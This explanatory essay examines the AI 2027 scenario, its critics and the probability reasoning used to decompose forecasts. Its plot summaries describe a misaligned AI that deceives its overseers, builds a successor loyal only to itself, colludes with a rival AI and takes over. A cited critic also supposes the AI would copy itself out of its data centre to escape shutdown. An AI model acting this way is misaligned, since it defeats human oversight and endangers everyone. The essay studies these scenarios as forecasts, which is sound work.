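# Learning from contested AI forecasts: detailed scenarios and structured disagreement

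## What is a detailed AI scenario, and what do its readers dispute?

A detailed AI scenario is a step-by-step account of one way that advanced AI could arrive and what might follow. Its writers assign events to specific months and years, invent companies and AI models, and continue the story to an ending, which may be human extinction, general prosperity or something in between. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Rodriguez and Cox, writing in 2026 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, say that millions of people have read it, including US vice president JD Vance. Many readers think it is wrong, some about the dates and some about nearly everything.

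### Scenarios, forecasts and timelines

A forecast assigns a probability to an event, or a probability distribution to a date or quantity. A scenario describes a single possible course of events. In the field, a person's "AI timeline" is their probability distribution over when a particular milestone will arrive. That milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do most of the thinking work people do.

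A scenario can be a recommendation rather than a prediction. In July 2026 the same team published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they call a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, until 2040. Scenarios can also come in sets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four classes of scenario for 2030, which the OECD developed and judges all plausible. In the first, progress stalls. A set like this shows readers a range of possible outcomes, whereas a single long story describes one in more detail.

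The title of *AI 2027* has caused a good deal of confusion, and clearing it up takes two more terms. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event. The median year is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. In a symmetrical distribution they coincide, but AI timelines are rarely symmetrical, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past and can slip by decades. Take an invented forecaster who in early 2025 held these views about AGI:

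| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 9% | 41% |
| 2030 | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
| 2032 to 2040 | 24% | 78% |
| After 2040, or never | 22% | 100% |

The most likely single year for AGI is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2031, so the median is four years later than the mode. This forecaster could name 2027 as the best single guess and still put the probability of AGI by the end of that year at 20%.

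In the footnotes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe the story as "something like our mode" and give their own median dates for AGI, which ranged from 2028 to 2035. Scott Alexander (2025) reported in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. In November 2025 the team added a note about the medians to the foreword to prevent misunderstandings.

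Forecasters also revise their timelines after a scenario is published. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives earlier dates than its authors' previous forecasts for the Automated Coder, their term for an AI whose coding help a leading lab would value so much that it would rather lose all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, while the scenario's text did not change.

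### What happens in AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025, companies sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents look impressive in demonstrations but bungle ordinary errands. By early 2026, OpenBrain is using its model Agent-1 to speed up its own AI research, and most of the later plot follows from this acceleration.

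*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. The team estimates that better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and growth in computing power for the other half, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Its algorithmic progress is only four times faster, because other bottlenecks remain and each additional coder adds less than the last.

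The milestones come quickly after that: a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI that does all the thinking in AI research at that level in August, one vastly better than the best human researcher in November, and superintelligence in December. To calculate these gaps, the team estimated how long each transition would take if only humans did the software work, then shortened that estimate to account for the speed-up they expected from AI.

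Meanwhile, China steals the weights of Agent-2 (the file of numbers that make up the trained model), and OpenBrain's leaders come to believe that a pause would be too risky. Agent-4, the September model, is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not those its makers intended. Its training rewarded success at tasks and, except in the narrow range where answers could be checked, rewarded answers that only looked honest as much as honest ones. Safety staff collect circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

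The text splits here into alternative endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to business, government and the military, then makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. A joint system replaces both and runs a booming robot economy. For a while, most diseases can be cured and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the system releases biological weapons and kills nearly everyone.

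In Kokotajlo and colleagues' "slowdown" ending, the same vote goes the other way. The company cuts the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until their accounts contradict each other. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 multiplies research speed by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, but its overseers can see what it is planning, and they learn from it how to train successors that have the intended goals. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, a treaty with China follows, and by 2030 people are settling the solar system.

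The team calls this branch "hopeful", but in it a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs, and nobody elected them to that job. Alexander uses the word "technofeudalism" in his summary of the outcome. The team endorses the choice to slow down but says it does not endorse much else in the branch.

### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI. Eli Lifland leads the all-time rankings of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean specialised in forecasting chip production. The four supplied the content, and Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote it to be readable.

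The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. This process first produced the race ending, which is where their guesses led. The slowdown ending came later and was harder to write, because they were now steering towards a good outcome from a bad starting position. It describes the most likely route they could find to an outcome they had already chosen. This difference affects how much weight each ending can bear as a prediction.

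The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, though the counts vary a little between its own pages. It describes the exercise as a four-hour role-play for 8 to 14 people. The role-play starts in April 2027 of the story, when a superhuman coder has just been built and China already has its weights. The team chose that point because it considers it the last one at which its account is close to a robust prediction. Most sessions end in superintelligence and a few in a world war. The named reviewers include Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near. The project also offered $2,500 for a good rival scenario, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on a forecast important enough to have altered the story.

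The team was less confident about the later parts of the scenario. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it thought the full progression from an AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to one that outperforms everyone at everything could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than depicted.

### The rival account

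The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared. The timing was a coincidence. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They expect AI to matter on that scale but deny that it will get there quickly.

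Their argument separates four stages that people tend to lump together. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads and work changes around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to raise the limits on the others. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses the example of self-driving cars. Developers must test the cars on real roads to find failures the software can learn from. This takes time, and people's reluctance to be test subjects makes it take longer. Later stages involve retraining, reorganisation and changes in law. These limits are the basis for the prediction that AI's transformative effects will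 take decades.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), gives some evidence from medicine. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024, although the models improved a great deal in those years. These figures are informative about a regulated profession, but they are a poor guide to trades such as programming, where nobody needs a licence to try a new tool.

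Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, while *AI 2027* depicts something like the modal outcome, and a fast one. That accounts for part of the difference between the two texts, but most of it is disagreement about how quickly AI will transform society. People whose median dates for AGI fall between 2028 and 2035, and who expect upheaval soon afterwards, still disagree with people who expect the upheaval to take decades.

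### Four disputes in one

Choosing between these accounts involves at least four questions, though readers often treat it as a single one, roughly whether AI will be a very big deal.

**How fast will capabilities grow?** *AI 2027* relies on the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found it doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The two camps disagree less on this question than their reputations suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis holds even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They were puzzled when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 persuaded people of it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the depicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Like the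 reaction to GPT-5, that estimate mostly concerns how fast capabilities grow.

**Will automated research speed that growth up?** This question is close to central for Alexander, because AI that improves AI could then improve it faster. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay, because they think the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, where better design can't remove them. *AI 2027* also includes bottlenecks. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking at about fifty times human speed, amount to some fifteen million researchers but yield only a fiftyfold gain. The two sides disagree about how much the bottlenecks limit progress. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved, so the question matters more to their position than the main text suggests.

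**How fast will AI spread through the economy?** In *AI 2027*, superintelligent managers direct factory workers by phone and headset, and the factories mass-produce robots within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that someone can expect AGI soon and still expect it to spread slowly, and treats the speed of diffusion as a separate dimension of disagreement. The current pace is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the common belief that AI is spreading at record speed confuses having access to AI with using it.

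**Will people stay in charge of such systems?** The two endings of *AI 2027* are similar on the first three questions but differ on this one. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control without first giving AI the right goals, and that this does not look especially hard. They say their economic and safety cases rest on largely different arguments, so a reader can accept one without the other.

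The answers still depend on each other. If AI became better than people at planning, persuasion and management, it could do some of the reorganising that now slows diffusion, and it would also be harder to supervise. For a similar reason, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against taking a position midway between the two accounts, which they regard as rival pictures of cause and effect rather than ends of a scale.

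Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to write a dated scenario. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. Pressed about 2035 or 2045, they replied that forecasting by scenario makes sense only within the other side's worldview. That reply challenges the whole exercise. It raises the question of whether a scenario is worth working through for someone who rejects its ending, or even its premises, and whether organised disagreement between such people improves anyone's beliefs about timelines. The two teams have debated repeatedly and have since written a joint essay. But on the speed of diffusion, where there is data, Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that each side seemed to grow more certain of its own reading as more evidence came out.

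## What can a reader learn from a scenario whose ending they reject?

A scenario reaches its ending only if every step before it happens, so a reader can think each step more likely than not and still find the ending very unlikely. If there are five steps at 60% each, the ending has about an 8% chance. Rejecting the ending of *AI 2027* therefore shows very little about which parts a reader doubts. Working through the story can help them find out, and the parts they accept may give them reason to act whatever happens afterwards.

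### Splitting an ending into steps

The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it, each estimated as if all the earlier steps had happened. These conditional probabilities are awkward for a sceptic to give, because someone who doubts that AI will soon automate coding must still say what would probably follow if it did.

In this invented example, an author and a critic each give probabilities to five steps modelled loosely on *AI 2027*:

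| Step, supposing the earlier ones have happened | Author | Critic | Author's figure divided by critic's | Share of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding at a leading company by a given date | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 36% |
| Automated coding makes AI research several times faster | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 20% |
| Companies and governments race on instead of stopping | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 5% |
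| The resulting AI has goals its makers did not intend, and they miss it | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 14% |
| That AI overpowers everyone who resists it | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 24% |
| Ending | 25% | 2.4% | 10.29 | |

The author thinks the ending is about ten times as likely as the critic does, and this ratio is the product of the five ratios above it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which can be divided into shares. The base-10 logarithm of the overall ratio, 10.29, is 1.012, and that of the ratio for automated coding, 2.33, is 0.368. Automated coding therefore accounts for 0.368/1.012, or about 36%, of the disagreement, and racing accounts for about 5%.

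The author and the critic disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, and more than a third of the gap between them comes from their disagreement about when AI will write software by itself. Discussing whether companies would race would barely bring them closer. However, this measure misses the importance of their disagreement about whether people will stop. The critic gives that a 20% chance and the author only 10%, a difference that would matter a good deal to someone negotiating a treaty.

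Now suppose that AI automates coding by the date. The critic's four remaining figures multiply to 8%, and the author's to 35%. The critic's original figures already implied the rise from 2.4% to 8%, so it doesn't reflect a change of opinion. If people are still writing the code after the date passes, both estimates for this path fall to zero, and the author's falls further.

The example also shows that a reader can support a precaution while rejecting the scenario's ending. Letting outside inspectors examine the models that companies use internally, for instance, would become useful as soon as AI makes AI research several times faster. The author gives those conditions a 56% chance and the critic gives them 15%. If the inspections are cheap enough, a 15% chance is enough for the critic to support them, even though the critic gives the catastrophe about one chance in forty.

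### Two real disputes, step by step

In the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and put a probability on each. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, to do the same. Carlsmith published the comparison in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

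| Premise, supposing the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 5% |
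| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters rated all of the first three premises higher than Carlsmith did, and those three multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. Their total in the bottom row is lower, but their doubts begin only at the point where AI starts to do serious damage, and they are most doubtful that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control. The dispute over the last row before the total is of a different kind. Carlsmith regards it as largely a matter of ethics, so no future event would settle it.

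Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and the philosopher David Thorstad both reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave probabilities for its six premises. Kokotajlo's overall probability of catastrophe was 65% and Thorstad's was 0.00002%. Yet they nearly agreed on whether people could build such systems by 2070 (77% and 75%) and agreed exactly on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe (98%). They disagreed sharply on whether safe systems would be much harder to build (75% and 0.1%) and whether damage would grow into disempowerment (95% and 0.5%). Measured in logarithms, as in the invented example, those two premises account for about 82% of the gap between their step-by-step figures.

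Thorstad's scepticism has since become more exact. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the "instrumental convergence thesis", roughly the claim that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power as a means to them. He thinks the leading defences of the thesis don't establish a version that strong. Someone who wants to change his mind would do better to start with an argument for the strong version than with charts of AI progress.

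### Why the authors put in so much detail

Carlsmith's argument has six short premises, while *AI 2027* includes named models, dates, committee votes and revenue figures. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare writing the scenario to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow their script. They say that writing out the full scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their view of how likely something was. They also wanted to make concrete predictions, and to have others disagree in public, so that people could judge years later who had been right.

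In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists what he changed his mind about while working on the scenario. One example is open-source AI, models that anyone can download and run. The team assumed that the best of these would continue to lag the leading companies' models by a year or two. In the scenario, the move from human-level AI to superintelligence also takes a year or two. Together, these assumptions imply that when the leading models overtake people, the downloadable ones are only somewhat better than those of 2025, which makes them a poor check on a superintelligence. Neither assumption is surprising on its own, and a reader could hold both for a long time without combining them.

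Alexander also came to expect that hacking would alarm governments before AI-designed diseases did, because AI was improving so quickly at coding and a hacker doesn't need a laboratory. Governments might then have some rules in place by the time AI could help make biological weapons. He concluded that events in such a fast scenario leave no time for a mass movement or new laws, so a great deal depends on the staff of a few companies. He suggested that safety-minded people should perhaps join those companies, but warned that he had not checked this with experts.

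Alexander helped write the scenario but was not persuaded by all of it. In the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run factory was producing a bomber every hour within three years of the government's request. The scenario has superintelligence carry out a comparable conversion of industry in about one year. He remains sceptical of this, though he admits he has only "vague heuristics" to set against the team's research.

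One participant says that months of work did all this for him. Readers get the connections ready-made, and probably get less practice at finding such connections themselves.

### Four readers who accepted part of the story

The published responses to *AI 2027* show readers parting company with it at quite different places.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepts most of the scenario's capability story for the sake of argument. He disputes the step in which humanity cannot defend itself. In the story, AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and he asks why defenders in such a world would have no better defences than today's.

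His main example is the biological attack that kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. He suggests that better air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by three, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by one and a half. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of eighteen, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles. He also argues that software makers could defend against hacking by using AI to find and fix flaws before release, and that people could defend against manipulation by using their own AI to analyse what they are told. He doesn't claim that people would come through such a war well, only that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of at least partly failing.

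Kokotajlo (2025) replied to Buterin point by point the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He objects that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. By 2028 the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their rivals, so the only systems able to build Buterin's defences are the ones planning the attack, and they could quietly neglect the defences that matter. If Kokotajlo is right, much of Buterin's doubt is about earlier steps in the scenario than the one he disputed, namely whether power ends up in one or two projects and whether all the best AIs share the same fault.

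The argument then narrowed to whether a six-month lead would be enough for the misaligned AI to win. Kokotajlo fears it would. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an AI with the intended goals, but he expects that getting the goals right would delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, commenting under the post, thought a six-month lag looked fine because even a superintelligence would need years to roll out physical infrastructure. Kokotajlo conceded that he expects real events to be messier than the story's clean strike, and says the team was under pressure to keep things short and simple.

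Buterin and Kokotajlo are surprisingly close on what to do. Buterin still favours slowing down superintelligence, research on giving AI the right goals, and rules that make AI companies more open. He is warier than many safety advocates of restricting open models and of racing China, because he sees a single dominant AI as the danger. He also wants defences that make the world harder to hurt, rather than a powerful authority that hunts down threats. Kokotajlo wrote that this preference might be the only item on Buterin's list he disagreed with.

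*Review: AI 2027*, in *Inference Magazine*, disagrees with the story from a much earlier point. The reviewer agrees that AI is on track to outdo the best human programmers, perhaps at any time from 2027 to 2035, but doubts that this would make research much faster. The team's background forecast is that these AI coders would multiply the pace of AI research by five. The reviewer's range runs from 20% faster to three times faster, because researchers already have more ideas than computing power to test them. In the story, the company has about 25 high-end chips for experiments per AI coder in March 2027. The reviewer would bet on a rival with a sixth as many AI coders and 20% more chips for experiments.

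The reviewer also rejects the scenario's arms race, arguing that great powers fear an unstable balance, so nobody in Washington would be "jubilant" at the chance of a decisive win over China. The reviewer endorses no policy in response, finding a pause in AI research "not compelling" and seeing sensible counterarguments to every other proposal. The reviewer's main remaining fear is that events will move too fast for anyone to respond.

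Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could be fatal, rejects the slowdown ending. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms quibbles with the race branch but considers it the only realistic one, and puts the most likely date for the loss of human control in 2028. Harms thinks the slowdown branch relies on "wildly optimistic miracles", and doubts that either president would take the danger of misaligned AI so seriously or that the two countries would keep an agreement. Harms also argues that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and prepared for a shutdown, probably by copying itself out of the data centre. Harms concludes that slowing down is urgent and that only a worldwide halt is likely to work. If the world does pause, it will have to deal with climate change and international conflict without a superintelligence to help,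 so Harms thinks those problems deserve investment now.

In *The AI 2027 Scenario*, the neurologist and science blogger Steven Novella (2026) thinks the scenario is unlikely as a whole but its basic elements are "individually plausible", and he doesn't single out any step. These judgments are consistent, for the reason given at the start of this section. He thinks the dates matter little, and asks whether readers would feel much better if he added twenty years. He wants regulation, technical guardrails and an international effort. In his summary of the plot, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to bring AI into line with human goals, but in *AI 2027* it does so to serve itself, so he may be accepting a slightly different story from the one the team wrote.

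The *Inference* reviewer accepts very fast progress in automated coding but finds no policy compelling, while Novella would readily push the whole timeline back twenty years and still wants rules. Agreeing on some of the steps isn't enough to settle what to do. People also have to agree on whether a given policy would work, which a scenario can illustrate but hardly prove. The four are good evidence that a reader can break a scenario into parts, but much weaker evidence that doing so changes anyone's mind, since none of them reports that the story changed their forecast.

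### When multiplying steps misleads

A chain of steps describes one path to an outcome, and there may be others. Suppose the critic in the invented example thinks that even if AI fails to automate coding by the date, there is a 3% chance of a similar catastrophe by some other route. That adds 2.1 percentage points and nearly doubles the critic's total, to 4.5%. Carlsmith also allows for other routes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't satisfy one of his premises.

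This matters for Buterin's argument about disease. Harms doubts that a superintelligence would need a biological weapon, so a reader who finds that weapon unconvincing does not yet have a reason to expect survival. Readers can avoid this mistake by estimating the path and the outcome separately. Listing extra paths can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how giving ten independent routes a modest-sounding 5% each implies a 40% chance that at least one of them happens.

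A harder problem is that when one step happens, the others tend to become more likely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had survived four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, which uses this as its main example, accepts that 2% may have been a reasonable forecast at the time. The more likely mistake was giving Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages, because a candidate who has survived the first four is evidently stronger than most people had thought.

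The same could happen to the critic. Suppose the critic privately gives the author's set of numbers a 20% chance of being right. Automated coding was 70% likely on the author's numbers and 30% likely on the critic's, so when it arrives, the critic should raise that 20% to about 37%. The critic's probability for the ending then rises to 18%, compared with 8% in the simple calculation. Few people make this update when they imagine a step coming true. They leave their other beliefs unchanged, so their probabilities for later steps come out too low.

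Long chains make this worse, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who gives each of ten steps at most an 80% chance will put the whole chain below 11%, whatever the subject. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concludes that nobody should reason this way and calls it "a doomed methodology".

That seems too strong, since the rule is correct and some outcomes do need many things to happen. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got a 0.4% chance of AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They admit that any ten-step framework is "almost fated to produce low odds" and say they guarded against this by thinking hard about each condition. Sometimes this lowered their estimate. They reasoned that a world close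 to such AI would be more prone to war and heavy regulation than today's, so reaching one step can make a later one less likely.

A forecaster can check for the bias by also estimating the probability of the ending directly and comparing the two results. The superforecasters' median for all six of Carlsmith's premises together was 1%, while their medians for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%. Part of that fivefold gap arises because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. The bias may well explain the rest. Carlsmith also rewrote his own argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he concedes that he was used to thinking in six. He replies to critics of the method that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go a certain way.

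An estimate of risk that is too low may still be high enough to act on. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms criticises a philosophy blogger for multiplying probabilities to reach too low a risk of extinction, but says that the blogger "gets the most important part right". The blogger's estimate was alarming enough to justify drastic efforts to slow AI development.

### Gripping stories and rejected premises

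A good writer could probably produce a gripping path to almost any ending, so a gripping scenario that ends in extinction is weak evidence that extinction is likely. The *Inference* reviewer thinks *AI 2027* reads like a "backwards rationalisation" of an outcome its authors already believed in. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't aiming at any particular ending, and they did write the race branch forwards, one period at a time. But selection can also happen after publication, because readers pass on gripping stories more than ones in which little happens.

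A detailed scenario also hides uncertainty, because it must give a single date, such as March 2027, even where the forecaster has a wide range. The *Inference* reviewer gives examples from the team's background research, in which Lifland estimated how long the remaining obstacles to a superhuman coder would take to overcome. His 80% range for one missing skill ran from two weeks to 18 months, and his range for making the system cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years.

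The best defence of a dramatic scenario is that readers can judge its evidence separately from its plot. Measurements of how quickly AI is improving at coding are as good in a thriller as in a dull report, and a reader can look them up and ignore the story. Readers who learn of a step they had never considered may reasonably raise its probability, but they have no such reason if the scenario only makes the ending easier to picture. Experiments on vivid scenarios test how well people distinguish learning something new from finding an outcome easier to imagine.

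Some readers reject the scenario at its first step. If the critic gave automated coding a 1% chance instead of 30%, the ending would come to 0.08%, and no argument about the later steps could raise it above 1%. Such a reader still learns that seeing automated coding happen would multiply their estimate a hundredfold, to the same 8% as before. They therefore have good reason to decide in advance what would count as automated coding, and perhaps to look for other early questions on which the two sides disagree.

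Narayanan and Kapoor are a harder case because they object to the list of steps as well as the probabilities. Asking them how likely an arms race would be after an explosion in AI research assumes a world they think is badly described. Kokotajlo's challenge to Buterin suits such readers better than estimating probabilities for his steps. He challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of a few pages, running to about 2035, with a clear point where it diverges from *AI 2027*. He predicted that Buterin would run into trouble as soon as he had to say who builds the defences and when, but said he hoped to be wrong.

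## Does a vivid scenario mislead its readers, and do rival scenarios correct it?

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, but it often makes people believe it more. Psychologists have measured this mistake in students and professional forecasters since the 1970s, and it is a problem for anyone who writes or reads detailed scenarios. One common remedy is to think through the opposite outcome, which has decent experimental support, though from tasks other than forecasting. Another is to read several scenarios instead of one. The evidence for this is mixed, and in the best-known test on political experts it worsened the judgment of the most open-minded.

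### How a detail makes a prediction more believable

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, because whenever both happen, each one happens. Judging the pair more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. In the standard demonstration, people read a personality sketch of a woman named Linda, who sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller. Many then rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who devised the problem, reported in 1983 that almost everyone ranked the options correctly when they removed the sketch and described Linda only as "a 31-year-old woman".

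They also tested the fallacy on forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high, although its prediction required an extra event. The first row below comes from a similar test on 245 students. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very large answers.

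| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| American oil consumption drops by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption drops by 30% | 0.36% |
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and the superpowers suspend relations | 0.47% |

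The forecasters can be defended fairly well. Different people gave the two estimates, so nobody contradicted themselves. Someone who read about Poland without having thought of it learned of a new route to a diplomatic break, and could reasonably give a higher estimate. On this view, the first group made the mistake by failing to think of Poland. This reading fits Tversky and Kahneman's guess that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who hears of a large drop in consumption probably thinks of a price rise unprompted.

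But people also make the mistake when they see both statements together. In another of their problems, Mr F. is a randomly chosen participant in a health survey of men in British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% judged it more probable that he "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" than that he "has had one or more heart attacks". The students learned nothing from the longer statement, since everybody knows that older men have more heart attacks. When the experimenters gave the age to an unrelated Mr G. instead, the error rate fell to 29%. Much of the error seems to come from the causal link between age and heart attacks.

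Another defence is that people misread the question. They may take "a heart attack and over 55" to mean "a heart attack, if he is over 55", or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman asked a new group the "if" question directly, and the average answer was 59%. Students who had committed the fallacy on the original question averaged 45%, so they weren't just answering the "if" question. To address the second misreading, the experimenters avoided the word "probable" and offered students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students could win $25 if their chosen sequence turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't win unless the shorter one does too, yet 65% of the 125 students playing for real money chose it.

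Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people anchor on how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. For example, people naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland. The answer is high, and it pulls up their estimate of the probability that both events will happen. A reader who finds that each chapter of *AI 2027* follows naturally from the one before is judging how likely each chapter is given the previous one, and could be right every time. The probability of the whole story is the product of these probabilities, as the previous section explained, and it feels much larger than it is.

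They also warn that scenarios favour plans that succeed. A plan succeeds in one way, through a series of likely steps, but it can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. Readers therefore tend to underrate the chance of failure, even when it is as probable as success. This applies to both endings of *AI 2027*, since Agent-4's plan works in one and the humans' plan works in the other. Endings in which somebody's plan goes wrong halfway are harder to write and to picture.

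These experiments don't show how often people commit the fallacy in ordinary reading, because the experimenters chose problems that would bring it out. The fallacy is also easy to reduce. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, 65% of students made the error. The rate was 31% when they first had to estimate the share of men over 55, 25% when the question described 100 men and asked how many, and 11% with both changes. A reader of a long scenario could do something similar by picturing 100 ways the next decade might go, counting those that contain the early steps, and then counting how many of those reach the ending. Applying the method to AI is an extrapolation from the heart-attack problem, but it is easy to try.

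### Imagining an outcome

A story can make an outcome seem more likely even if it adds no other events. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had learned anything new about the voters from the exercise. Carroll published the result in 1978 with a second experiment, on a college football team's coming season, whose results pointed in the same direction.

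Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in 1991, including many in which people had to explain an outcome instead of imagining it. He argued that people doing either task temporarily assume the outcome is true, interpret the evidence under that assumption, and don't fully drop it when they finish.

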